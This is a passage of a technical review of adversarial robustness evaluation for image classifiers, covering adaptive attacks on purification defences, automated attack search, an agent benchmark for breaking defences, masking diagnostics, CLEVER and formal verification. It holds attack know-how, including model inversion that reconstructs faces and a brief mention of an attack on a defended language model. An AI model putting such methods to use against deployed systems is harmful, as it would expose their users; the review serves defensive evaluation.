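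Du and colleagues save the adversarial images, purify each one many times and use the average output, so that a single unlucky run doesn't count as a success for the attack. When they applied this procedure to DiffAttack's code, DiffPure kept 61.57% accuracy, compared with the 46.88% reported in the DiffAttack paper. With their exact gradients, it kept 42.75%.

The table lists results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at the same budget:

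| Evaluation | Gradient | Counting rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | BPDA | One purification | 81.40% |
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint method | One purification | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | Shortened purification | One purification | 46.84% |
| Du and colleagues | Exact | Average output of 50 | 42.75% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | Majority of 10 | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | Any of 10 fails | 17.19% |

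The evaluations by Du and Kassis used different classifiers, and Kassis and colleagues tested only 256 images, so their estimate has a confidence interval of about 6 points either way. Given these differences, the two estimates near 40% agree fairly well. Both are slightly below the 44.04% accuracy that the standard adversarially trained network from 2017 kept under AutoAttack, and far below the current leader's 73.71%. DiffPure still gives an ordinary classifier some robustness, but it slows predictions, and users would have to run it several times per image to get that robustness.

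Exact gradients also made some special techniques unnecessary. Kassis and colleagues combined their gradients with DiffAttack's extra losses and with DiffHammer's selective method. Against DiffPure under the majority vote, DiffAttack's losses left accuracy at 39.45%, the same as the plain attack, and DiffHammer's method left it at 38.28%, a difference of three images. Against GDMP, DiffHammer's method left accuracy at 25.39%, whereas the plain attack reduced it to 16.8%. These results support the advice to keep attacks simple.

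Kassis and colleagues also designed an attack that makes smooth changes across many neighbouring pixels, which reduced accuracy to at most 3.13% even under a majority vote. The attack limits the change with a measure of visual similarity instead of a norm, so the result does not refute a claim about L-infinity perturbations of 8/255, but it is a good reason not to deploy these defences.

### Searching for attacks automatically

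Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", since no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. But they also say that they used only known tools, which suggests that a program could search through combinations of them. Yao and colleagues built such a program. It can choose among eight kinds of attack and several losses, apply EOT, replace a layer's gradient using BPDA, or remove a layer altogether. The search works as follows:

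1. Modify the network in different ways, attack each version with Auto-PGD, and keep the version whose adversarial examples work best on the original.
2. Try 64 combinations of attack, settings and loss on 100 images, using the results so far to choose the next combination.
3. Keep the best quarter, double the number of images and test again, until one attack remains.
4. Set aside the images that this attack breaks, and search for a second and then a third attack on the rest.

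On 10 of the 24 models tested, the search found attacks that lowered accuracy by 3.0 to 50.8 points more than AutoAttack did. On the other 14, its attacks were about as strong as AutoAttack's and typically twice as fast. The search gained almost nothing on leading adversarially trained networks, which fits other evidence that AutoAttack misses few adversarial examples on these networks.

For three defences, Yao and colleagues compare the search with attacks that people had designed. Lower accuracy again means a stronger attack.

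| Defence | AutoAttack | Search | Designed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector by Stutz and colleagues | 77.64% | 39.54% | 31.6% |
| k-WTA, adversarially trained | 5.40% | 2.31% | 0.16% |
| Detector by Hu and colleagues | 6.25% | 3.07% | 0% |

In each case, Yao and colleagues left the human attack's key component out of the search, so the program had to find another way to attack. It came close to the human result on two defences. On the first, it beat that result, reaching 26.87%, when they let it combine eight attacks instead of three.

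Another k-WTA network, tested at a budget of 4/255, shows the main weakness of the method. AutoAttack left 64.91% accuracy, and the search with its normal time limit left 63.56%. When Yao and colleagues raised the limit to 30 seconds per image for each attack, the search found an attack that left only 17.70%. Finding this attack took about 26 hours, and running it took another 38. Somebody who had read the k-WTA paper would have known that the longer search was worthwhile, because the defence is designed to ruin the gradients.

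### Agents that read the code

A language model can read the paper and the code, as a human evaluator does. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tests how well agents built on such models can break defences. An agent receives a description of a defence and its code, and must write a program that produces adversarial images. The benchmark then measures the defence's accuracy on those images, so an agent gets no credit for a plausible explanation.

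To collect the defences, Carlini, Rando and colleagues searched more than 600,000 papers and found 211 that presented suitably varied defences with public code, according to an earlier version of their paper (2025). Most of the code no longer ran, even after hours of work, which left 51 implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 defences from a self-study course, where published methods had been rewritten to be easy to analyse.

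| Agent | Exercise defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

The two single models did about equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defences, so success on tidy exercises is a poor guide to success on research code. The agents also had some advantages. Several of the defences already had published attacks, though giving an agent the attack paper did not help it much in the earlier tests. Some defences fail under gradient-free attacks, which require little understanding of the defence. The team may also have run a defence with poor settings, so breaking that implementation does not prove that the method itself is useless.

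These scores date from mid-2025, so they are weak evidence of what agents can do at the end of 2026. There seem to be no published results on this benchmark for models released in 2026. Newer models would probably score higher, since the best single agent's score on real defences rose from 21% to 30% between the two versions of the paper.

The claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated now looks too strong, although it holds for a fixed list of attacks. A search program has found attacks that match or beat some designed by people, and an agent can in principle follow the whole method of reading about a defence, guessing its weakness and testing the guess. Evaluators can already use both to find attacks, but a failed attack is hard to interpret. If an agent breaks 37% of real defences, its score does not show which of the rest are robust and which it failed to analyse correctly.

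### Overrated defences beyond image classification

Language models have the same problem, and *Auto-ART* cites a stronger attack that raised the success rate against a defended model from 2% to 50%.

In a model inversion attack, an attacker uses a trained network to reconstruct recognisable images of its training data, such as the faces of particular people. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) observe in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* that researchers usually test defences against model inversion with one fixed attack, even when the defence changes the gradients that the attack follows.

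The new attack differed from the standard one only in its loss and its learning rate, which was ten times higher. On a standard set of face images, the share of reconstructions that an independent classifier recognised as the right person rose by a factor of 1.16 to 6.59, depending on the model. The largest increases were among the defences with the strongest reported privacy. For NegLS, which suppresses the attacker's gradients, the share rose from 10.5% to 69.2%. The share also rose for an undefended network, from 82.3% to 96.9%. NegLS still offered some protection, but much less than it had appeared to under the standard attack.

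The independent classifier also introduced error. For one adversarially trained network, it recognised 43.0% of the reconstructions, while a second classifier, which Smith and colleagues had adversarially trained, recognised 90.1% of the same images.

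## Checking the evaluation and reporting it

Since a weak attack and a robust network can produce the same measured accuracy, an evaluator also has to test the attack.

### Four warning signs

Athalye and colleagues describe four results that suggest masked gradients:

- A single-step attack beats an iterative one. The iterative attack can correct its direction as it goes, so if it does worse, it has probably got stuck at a local peak of the loss.
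- A black-box attack beats a white-box one. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can and also has the gradients, so those gradients are probably misleading.
- An attack with an unlimited budget leaves some images correctly classified. The attacker could simply swap in a picture of something else, so a working attack should reduce accuracy to zero.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack missed. Athalye and colleagues suggest drawing 100,000 or more points from the allowed region. Sampling uses no information about the network, so it should be much the weaker method.

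Every defence they knew of that masked its gradients showed at least one of these signs, though they say the list may not cover every case. Defences that use randomness can also show the last sign without masking their gradients, because enough attempts will eventually hit an unlucky draw.

Carlini and colleagues add in their 2019 guidelines that a larger budget should never make an attack less successful. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) ran checks of this kind on 25 CIFAR-10 networks. The table shows accuracy for five of them, with a budget of 8/255 in every column except unlimited PGD. SPSA is the black-box attack that estimates gradients from scores.

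| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD | SPSA | Unlimited PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with PGD, 8/255 | 66.0% | 35.0% | 29.5% | 39.0% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Trained with FGSM, 16/255 | 71.0% | 77.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradient clipping | 93.0% | 54.0% | 11.5% | 41.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 91.5% | 76.0% | 73.5% | 73.0% | 4.0% | 39.0% |
| Feature scattering | 87.0% | 71.5% | 67.5% | 67.0% | 0.0% | 39.0% |

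The network trained with FGSM was more accurate under FGSM than on clean images, and its accuracy rose further, to 88.5%, when the perturbation budget doubled. It had probably learned to infer the correct label from the perturbation. Yet FGSM did not lower this network's accuracy more than PGD did, so the first warning sign was absent. Gomes therefore also treats a large gap between FGSM and stronger attacks as a sign of masking.

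An evaluation can show no clear sign of gradient masking and still overestimate robustness, as happened with feature scattering. FGSM was weaker than PGD, SPSA lowered accuracy only half a point more than PGD, and unlimited PGD succeeded on every image. Yet AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 39.0%, more than 28 points below PGD's estimate. These checks compare attacks with one another, so they may miss a weakness that all the attacks share, as happened with imbalanced gradients.

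A better clue in this case was how slowly accuracy fell as the budget grew. Doubling the budget to 16/255 lowered feature scattering's accuracy under PGD only from 67.5% to 61.5%. The same change lowered the accuracy of the network by Carmon and colleagues, whose robustness has held up well, from 59.0% to 33.0%.

### A black-box check on kernel machines

Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) used SPSA to check their PGD results in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*. A kernel machine classifies an input by its similarity to the training examples. A random feature classifier approximates a kernel machine with many random functions, which makes it faster on large datasets.

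One type, the Laplacian random feature classifier, showed severe gradient masking. One such classifier had a clean accuracy of 89.43% on KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 84.62% under PGD but 30.12% under SPSA. At 20/255, it was 81.08% under PGD and 8.55% under SPSA.

Yadav and colleagues attribute the masking to the random functions, which are waves whose frequencies are drawn from a distribution with many extreme values. Very high frequencies probably make the loss ripple over tiny distances. SPSA can estimate the loss's slope across these ripples, as it did across rounded pixels.

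For the other kernel machines, SPSA was weaker than PGD, and Yadav and colleagues found no evidence of gradient masking. This is less reassuring where SPSA was very weak, as on a Laplacian support vector machine at 32/255, where SPSA left 76.26% accuracy and PGD left 26.91%. The true accuracy could be well below 26.91% without SPSA revealing it. All the white-box attacks used cross-entropy loss, so an attack with a margin loss would be a useful check on the paper's main claim that kernel machines are more robust than ordinary neural networks.

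### Has the attack converged?

An attack has converged if more computation no longer improves it. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps and confirming that the success rate does not rise.

In *MemLoss*, Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2025) went much further than doubling. Their defence is adversarial training that reuses adversarial examples from earlier passes through the data. They attacked a CIFAR-10 network with PGD at a budget of 8/255, first with more steps and then with more random starts of 40 steps each.

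| Steps, one start | Accuracy | Starts, 40 steps each | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 52.23% | 1 | 52.23% |
| 200 | 52.13% | 5 | 51.94% |
| 500 | 52.10% | 10 | 51.86% |
| 1,000 | 52.10% | 20 | 51.82% |

Raising the number of steps from 40 to 1,000 lowered accuracy by only 0.13 points. Running 40 steps from each of 20 starts lowered it by 0.41 points with 800 steps in total, so restarts were the better use of computation. Both drops were small, so the attack was already close to its limit.

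Convergence shows only that running this attack longer with this loss would barely lower accuracy further, so it doesn't establish Mahdi and colleagues' conclusion that the network is free of gradient obfuscation. They also attacked a version trained for 70 epochs instead of 50. Its accuracy was 52.97% under PGD with 40 steps and five starts, 50.89% under 40-step PGD with the margin loss, and 49.79% under AutoAttack. Changing the loss lowered the estimate by about 2 points, far more than extra steps had on the 50-epoch version.

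Results can also stop changing when the attack hasn't found the highest loss. Fixed-step PGD may be cycling, so an evaluator should vary the step size too. Auto-PGD's shrinking steps can flatten the end of its loss curve even when the search began badly. Its schedule depends on the total number of iterations, so a fair test compares complete runs of different lengths.

### Six indicators of attack failure

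In *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues turned checks like these into six automated measurements, each of which points to a possible fix.

| Indicator | What triggers it | Suggested repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the computation returns an error | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss at 100 random points very close to the image differs by at least 10% on average | EOT |
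| Silent success | The attack finds an adversarial example but returns a later point that is not adversarial | Return the best point found |
| Incomplete optimisation | At least 1% of the total improvement in the loss comes in the last 10 steps | More steps or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | The example fools the substitute that the attacker used but not the real defence | Include the whole defence in the attack |
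| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with an unlimited budget | A different loss |

For the incomplete optimisation indicator, the program tracks the best loss found so far. Suppose an attack raises the loss from 0.50 to 2.40 in its first 40 steps and to 2.50 in the last 10. The last 10 steps contributed 0.10 of the total increase of 2.00, or 5%, so the attack needs to run for longer.

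Silent success was a widespread programming error in which attack code returned the last point of the search even if an earlier one had fooled the network. Pintor and colleagues found it in the PGD code of Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks, the four most widely used attack libraries.

The order of the checks saves computation. An evaluator tests for unavailable gradients and unstable predictions on ten random images before running the attack, because either problem would make a full run useless. After the run, the evaluator checks for silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure. If the attack still fails and no indicator is triggered, the evaluator tries it with an unlimited budget on a few images.

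Pintor and colleagues repeated the evaluations of seven defences on 100 images each and then applied the repairs. Every figure below is a robust accuracy.

| Defence | Original attack | Indicators triggered | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | Unavailable gradients, unconstrained failure | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 67% | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 9% |
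| Random input transformations | 32% | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation | 0% |
| Diverse ensemble | 48% | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 0% |
| Detector based on local changes in the output | 77% | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 1% |
| JPEG compression with misleading gradients | 74% | Transfer failure | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 3% |

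On k-Winners-Take-All, the repaired attack still triggered two indicators, which correctly suggested that a stronger attack would lower the 9% further. Tramèr and colleagues had reduced such networks to nearly 0% with ten times as many random perturbations per step.

The checks are still necessary with Auto-PGD, because which loss works better depends on the defense. Against defensive distillation, the model kept 99% accuracy when the attack used cross-entropy and 0% when it used the DLR loss. Against the detector based on local changes, accuracy was 3% with cross-entropy and 68% with DLR.

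Pintor and colleagues ran ordinary PGD on two controls, an undefended network and an adversarially trained one, and no indicator was triggered. They also ran Auto-PGD on six other published defences. With an unlimited budget, the attack failed on at least two of ten images for each defence. They conclude that all six evaluations are unreliable, which seems too strong for at least some of them. On the network by Carmon and colleagues, unlimited Auto-PGD failed on three or four of the ten images, while Gomes's unlimited PGD succeeded on every image. Auto-PGD scales its first steps to the budget, so an enormous budget may disrupt the search in a way that does not matter at a budget of 8/255.

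The two numerical thresholds also need caution, because Pintor and colleagues set them using the same networks they then tested. On the measure of unstable predictions, the networks with the problem averaged 41% and 100% and the rest were at 3% or below, so the 10% threshold separated them clearly, but another kind of defence could score between 3% and 41%.

### Planting adversarial examples

The indicators look for known problems in an attack. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, instead test whether the attack can find adversarial examples that certainly exist. For each clean image, the test works as follows:

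1. Keep every layer of the network except the last.
2. Draw random points from well inside the allowed region and others from its edge.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes, one for the clean image and the inner points and the other for the edge points.
4. Skip the image if the new layer cannot separate the two groups perfectly. Otherwise, every edge point is a known adversarial example.
5. Rescale the new layer so that its logits cover the same range as the original ones, because an attack that fails on very large logits should also fail here.
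6. Run the original attack on the new classifier.

The test score is the share of images on which the attack finds an adversarial example, and Zimmermann and colleagues require at least 0.95. An attack that scores 0.60 has missed adversarial examples on 40% of the images, so its failure on the real defence is weak evidence that the defence is robust.

The test also has to be hard enough. As a control, the evaluator tries about as many random points as the attack makes queries. If random guessing succeeds nearly as often as the attack, a high score doesn't show that the attack works. Using more inner points, or placing the decision boundary closer to the edge points, makes the test harder. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack almost always succeeds. Because this makes the attack likely to pass, the comparison with random guessing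 is very important.

They tested one defence with three attacks of different strengths. Its accuracy was 32.32% under PGD, 8.16% under Auto-PGD and 0.71% under FAB. As they made the test harder, PGD and Auto-PGD succeeded less often while FAB still succeeded every time, so the test distinguished the strongest attack from the other two.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen defences. All thirteen evaluations had overestimated robustness, and eleven failed the test, including those of two defences that nobody had broken before. One of these two defences, by Sarkar and colleagues, had a reported accuracy of 60.15%, but the attack used to evaluate it scored only 0.04 on the test. The code had let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. After fixing this and raising the number of attack steps from 20 to 75, Zimmermann and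 colleagues measured a test score of 1.0 and a robust accuracy of at most 1%.

The other, by Yang and colleagues, was a detector. There are two tests for detectors. In the first, the planted examples must get past the detector, and in the second, the attack must find one that the detector rejects. An attack that doesn't account for the detector may pass one test by luck but is unlikely to pass both. The original attack scored 0.26 and 0.63. A new attack that was also designed to avoid detection scored 0.99 and reduced accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

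The two flawed evaluations that passed show what the test can miss. In one, random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy. In the other, the attack moved images away from the network's predicted label instead of the correct one, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The test cannot reveal this flaw, because the new classifier labels every clean image correctly by construction.

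A failed test shows that the attack is weak, but not whether the defence works. For four of the thirteen defences, the improved attack broke the defence but still failed the test, so a stronger attack probably exists. Passing the test is necessary but doesn't prove that the attack is strong enough, because replacing the last layer may remove the feature that hinders the attack, such as imbalanced gradients between ten classes. The test has only two classes, so an evaluator who uses the DLR loss must choose a different loss for it.

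### Measuring masking on a scale

Most of these checks show only whether gradients are masked, not how severely. Gomes proposes measurements that take little compute and would allow comparisons between networks. Two of them are based on the observation that, on networks with masked gradients, the loss rose sharply very close to the image and then dropped again. One is the average length of the gradient, which should be large when the loss has such a spike. The other is the cosine similarity between the FGSM direction and the direction that PGD finds, which should be low when the gradient FGSM uses is misleading.

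Gomes reports that some of the proposed measurements capture the extent of masking, but neither gradient length nor the similarity measure is reliable on its own. Saturation produces gradients near zero, so a short gradient can also accompany masking. The similarity measure depends on PGD finding a good direction, and it worked for Pan's collapsed network because PGD could still break that network.

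In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) tested whether the path PGD takes reveals how robust a network is. The study compared three small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing. One had ordinary training, and the other two had adversarial training at budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. Durgule recorded every step of a 20-step attack on 3,000 images per network.

The two adversarially trained networks had similar loss curves, ending at 0.39 and 0.44, but their robust accuracies at a budget of 0.2 were 8.35% and 68.24%. Durgule concludes that loss curves do not reliably show robustness. The comparison doesn't support this conclusion well, because the loss curves came from attacks at a budget of 0.1. At that budget, the networks had accuracies of 72.98% and 75.26%, so one would expect similar curves.

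The result on gradient directions is more useful. At the start of the attack, successive gradients had an average cosine similarity of 0.76 on the network trained at 0.1 and only 0.20 on the one trained at 0.2. But the second network was more robust at both budgets, so low similarity between successive gradients does not by itself show that an accuracy is inflated. Durgule also found that the step at which each image first fails separates the networks most clearly, which is unsurprising because the share of images that never fail is almost the same as robust accuracy.

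### What to report

Readers need enough detail to judge the attack and improve on it, starting with the threat model. It might be enough to state that the attacker knows the network's weights and the defence's code but not its random seed, wants any wrong label, and may change each colour value by up to 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. The scale matters because conventions differ. For example, Athalye and colleagues divide L2 distances by the number of pixels, so their figures are far smaller than ordinary L2 norms.

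The report should then give clean accuracy, the number of test images and every attack's settings, including the loss, step size, number of steps, restarts and random samples. Readers can't tell exactly what was run from the name of a well-known attack. Yadav and colleagues, for example, list AutoAttack among their attacks but ran only its first component, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. The report should also give library versions, because the silent success error affected particular releases. For a random defence, it should also state the rule for counting a failure.

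Carlini and colleagues ask evaluators to plot accuracy against perturbation budget, increasing the budget until the attack succeeds on every image. Accuracy at 8/255 alone would not show that feature scattering's accuracy declines slowly as the budget grows, or that an attack never reduces accuracy to zero. They also warn against averaging accuracy over several attacks, because weak attacks raise the average.

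The report should also include attacks that failed, with their settings and evidence that they were working correctly. Otherwise, other researchers may waste time repeating them or assume that nobody tried an obvious idea. A line such as "SPSA, 8,192 samples per step, no further images broken" is more useful than a general claim that the defence resists black-box attacks.

Most of the 2019 advice still holds, but researchers often neglected it. Pintor and colleagues blame the difficulty of applying it by hand, and they cite work by Popovic and colleagues showing that evaluators can overestimate robustness even when they follow it. Later tools automate part of the work. AutoAttack prints warnings about problems such as randomness and zero gradients. RobustBench automates the check for the second warning sign by flagging an evaluation if Square Attack gives a lower accuracy than the gradient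 attacks. Unlike the earlier checks, planted examples demonstrate that the attack can succeed on a network much like the one under test.

Carlini and colleagues also ask developers to release their code and trained weights. Critics can find errors in the code that no description of the method would reveal, such as the changing statistics in the evaluation by Sarkar and colleagues. They also need the weights because retraining may not reproduce the same network. For instance, a critic who retrains a TRADES network with another random seed might test one without masked gradients.

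## Bounding robustness from below

Even an attack that passes every check gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A lower bound needs an argument that covers every point in the allowed region, including those no attack has tried.

### The CLEVER score

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proposed a score called CLEVER, which estimates how far an attacker must move an image before the network can make an error. It is based on the idea that the margin cannot reach zero over a short distance unless it falls steeply somewhere along the way.

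Let $g(x)=z_y(x)-z_j(x)$ be the lead of the correct class $y$ over another class $j$. By the mean value theorem, any perturbation $\delta$ satisfies

$$g(x+\delta)=g(x)+\nabla g(x+s\delta)^{\top}\delta$$

for some $s$ between 0 and 1. Hölder's inequality limits the last term to the product of two norms, so

$$g(x+\delta)\ge g(x)-L\,\|\delta\|_p,\qquad L=\max_{\|x'-x\|_p\le R}\|\nabla g(x')\|_q.$$

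Here $L$ is the largest gradient norm in a region of radius $R$, and $1/p+1/q=1$. For an L2 budget, the gradient's norm is also L2, while for an L-infinity budget it is the sum of the absolute entries. If $g(x)/L$ is within $R$, the lead stays positive for every perturbation smaller than $g(x)/L$.

With a lead of 2 and a largest gradient norm of 4, no perturbation smaller than 0.5 can put class $j$ ahead. The smallest such bound over all wrong classes covers every possible error. In the toy network from the first section, the gradient of the margin is the same everywhere, so the bound equals the true distance of 0.03. In a deep network, the bound is usually well below the true distance, because the margin rarely falls at its steepest rate all the way to the decision boundary.

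Finding $L$ exactly is impractical for a deep network, so Weng and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They draw 500 batches of 1,024 random points within a radius of 5 of the image, compute the gradient norm at each point and keep the largest from each batch. The largest sampled norm can underestimate $L$ but never exceed it, and an underestimate would make the computed radius too large. To correct for this, they use extreme value theory, which describes how the maxima of large samples are distributed. They fit a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper limit, to the 500 maxima and take that limit as $L$. This requires 512,000 gradients for one image and one target class, compared with 1,900 backward passes for a full run of AutoAttack.

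CLEVER is an estimate because it extrapolates from the sampled maxima. The fitted distribution passed a goodness-of-fit test on nearly all images, but the test only compares the distribution's shape with those maxima, so it cannot detect a small, steep region that no sample hit.

If the score were a true lower bound, no attack could find an adversarial example closer to the original image than the score. On Inception-v3, an ImageNet network, the Carlini-Wagner attack found closer examples for 15% to 25% of images in L2, depending on the target class. On two other ImageNet networks, it did so for at most 4%. Weng and colleagues describe the Inception-v3 differences as fairly small. Their averages include larger differences, such as on an MNIST network that caps its activations, where the average score for the least likely target class was 3.31 but the attack needed an average perturbation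 of only 2.35. An activation at its cap has zero gradient, which may be why the score was too high.

### The staircase objection

Goodfellow's response, *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, puts the main objection in a few words: "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". The counterexample places a staircase function in front of a fragile network:

$$h(x)=\frac{\lceil cx\rceil}{c}.$$

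With $c=255$, this rounds each pixel to one of the brightness levels in an ordinary image file, so the network works as before. But rounding has zero gradient at almost every point, so the estimate of $L$ is zero and the score rises to its maximum, $R$, although the network is still fragile.

The theorem behind CLEVER requires a finite limit on the slope, and a staircase with jumps has none, so Goodfellow replaces each jump with a steep, narrow ramp. The theorem then applies, but its true bound is close to zero because the ramps are so steep. If the ramps are narrow enough, CLEVER's samples will almost certainly miss them. For a CIFAR-10 image, 512,000 samples contain about 1.6 billion pixel values. If the ramps take up a trillionth of each step, the chance that even one value lands on a ramp is about 0.16%.

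Goodfellow adds that computer arithmetic can have the same effect without any staircase. For example, the network's units can saturate until their gradients round to zero. CLEVER does not detect this, so a user cannot tell from a high score whether the network is robust.

In *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) reply that the score is a white-box tool, so an evaluator who knows about the staircase can apply BPDA. They also point out that CLEVER uses logits, which avoids saturation in the final probabilities, and that its many random samples should escape small regions of masked gradients.

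In a test of BPDA on a DenseNet for ImageNet, with the second most likely class as the target, the average score was 0.142 for the plain network, 0.102 with each colour reduced to 3 bits and 0.115 with JPEG compression. Neither transformation raised the score, so BPDA prevented the false increase that Goodfellow predicted.

This works on the staircase example, but only for evaluators who know about the staircase. Adversarial training with FGSM can mask gradients without adding any component that BPDA could replace. Using logits does not help with saturated units deeper in the network either.

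The theorem also no longer supports the CLEVER score when BPDA is used, because the gradients are not those of the function under test. Suppose the toy network rounds its pixels to the nearest tenth and receives $(0.50,\,0.24)$. The rounded input is $(0.5,\,0.2)$, with a margin of 0.3, so CLEVER with BPDA gives 0.03. But raising the second pixel by only 0.02 makes it round to 0.3, and the network makes an error.

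CLEVER is therefore more useful as a diagnostic than as a bound. Weng and colleagues suggest that a large gap between the score and the distance found by an attack may mean a better attack exists. This is worth checking, but the gap could also come from a loose bound.

### Limiting the slope by design

The same formula gives a proven lower bound if $L$ is a guaranteed upper limit on the slope. Multiplying the limits for each layer gives such an $L$, but for an ordinary network the product is usually far too high to be useful. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains how to build networks whose layers keep the slope below a chosen limit.

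In a network that is 1-Lipschitz in the L2 norm, moving the input by some distance moves the logit vector by at most the same distance. The difference between two logits can then change by at most $\sqrt2$ times that distance, so a margin of 2 between the top two logits proves robustness up to a radius of about 1.41. Computing this certificate takes a single forward pass. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, gives a similar theorem for other norms.

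The Lipschitz restriction has to be part of the network from the start, and it makes high accuracy harder to reach. However, these networks are becoming easier to scale. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) trained Lipschitz networks with one to two billion parameters on ImageNet, and improved certified accuracy at a radius of 1 by up to 8% over earlier ones.

### Propagating bounds through the layers

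For an ordinary network, a verifier can calculate the possible outputs for all inputs in the allowed region. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, starts with the lowest and highest value of each pixel and calculates a range for every unit, layer by layer. If the lowest possible margin is positive, the network is robust on that image.

Consider a network with one input $x$, currently 0, and a budget of 0.1. Its hidden units use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and its margin is

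$$0.15-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

Each hidden unit can take any value from 0 to 0.1, so interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −0.05 on the margin, which does not prove robustness. The true lowest margin is 0.05, because one of the two units is always zero. Interval arithmetic misses this because it ignores that both units depend on the same input.

The errors in interval bound propagation build up with depth. Linear bound propagation, used in CROWN, reduces them by bounding each unit with linear functions of the input instead of fixed numbers. Both methods are incomplete, which means that a positive bound proves robustness but a negative one doesn't show whether the network is robust.

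### Complete verification by branching

A complete verifier splits the problem into cases until it can settle each one. In the example, it would consider $x\ge0$ and $x\le0$ separately. One hidden unit is zero in each case, so the lowest margin is 0.05 in both, and the network is robust.

Larger networks have many units that could be on either side of zero, and every split can double the number of cases. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) notes that the exact problem is NP-hard and that complete verifiers take exponential time in the worst case. In practice, a verifier returns a proof, a counterexample or a timeout.

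The verifier α,β-CROWN won the annual neural network verification competition in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen et al., *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). It computes linear bounds, tightens them by gradient ascent, splits the unresolved cases and uses each split to tighten the next bounds. It processes many cases at once on a GPU. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi et al., 2026) computes upper and lower bounds on the worst-case margin during the search and stops when the two are close enough. Its upper bounds were much tighter than PGD's.

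On the competition's main track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote over two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs PGD and then computes two kinds of linear bounds, solved 1,551. So an evaluator can settle many cases without a specialised verifier, although the competition problems are not a random sample of real ones.

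A proof also depends on the software that produces it. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN did so once, and Agate, which had a late programming error, did so 955 times. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while the deployed network uses finite precision, so rounding can change how the network classifies inputs near the decision boundary. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require the tools to supply proofs, presumably so that others can check them.

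### The size of network that verifiers handle

The 2026 competition included residual networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. Verifiers had 100 seconds per image. The competition's vision transformers had only about 70,000 parameters and were tested with a perturbation budget of 1/255. The competition also included VGG-16, an ImageNet network with 138 million parameters, but some of its 18 problems allowed changes to only one pixel.

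Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported eight teams and 25 benchmarks. The 2026 competition had eleven teams and 30 benchmarks. The CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and VGG-16 benchmarks all date from 2022, which suggests that the practical limit for ordinary image classifiers has moved little. That limit is still a few million parameters when every pixel can change.

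Training can affect how easy a network is to verify more than its size does. Certified training adds the propagated bounds to the training loss, which makes the network easier to verify. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma compared two seven-layer CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture. At 8/255, α,β-CROWN proved robustness on 35.84% of images for the network with certified training. For the network with ordinary adversarial training, it proved robustness on none of the first ten images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The difference is large, although ten images are too few to conclude that the second network's share is zero.

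### Randomised smoothing

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) build a new classifier $g$ from a network $f$ without analysing $f$. The new classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy with $f$, and returns the most common answer.

Suppose $f$ returns the top class with probability at least $p_A$ and any other class with probability at most $p_B$. Then no perturbation with an L2 norm below

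$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

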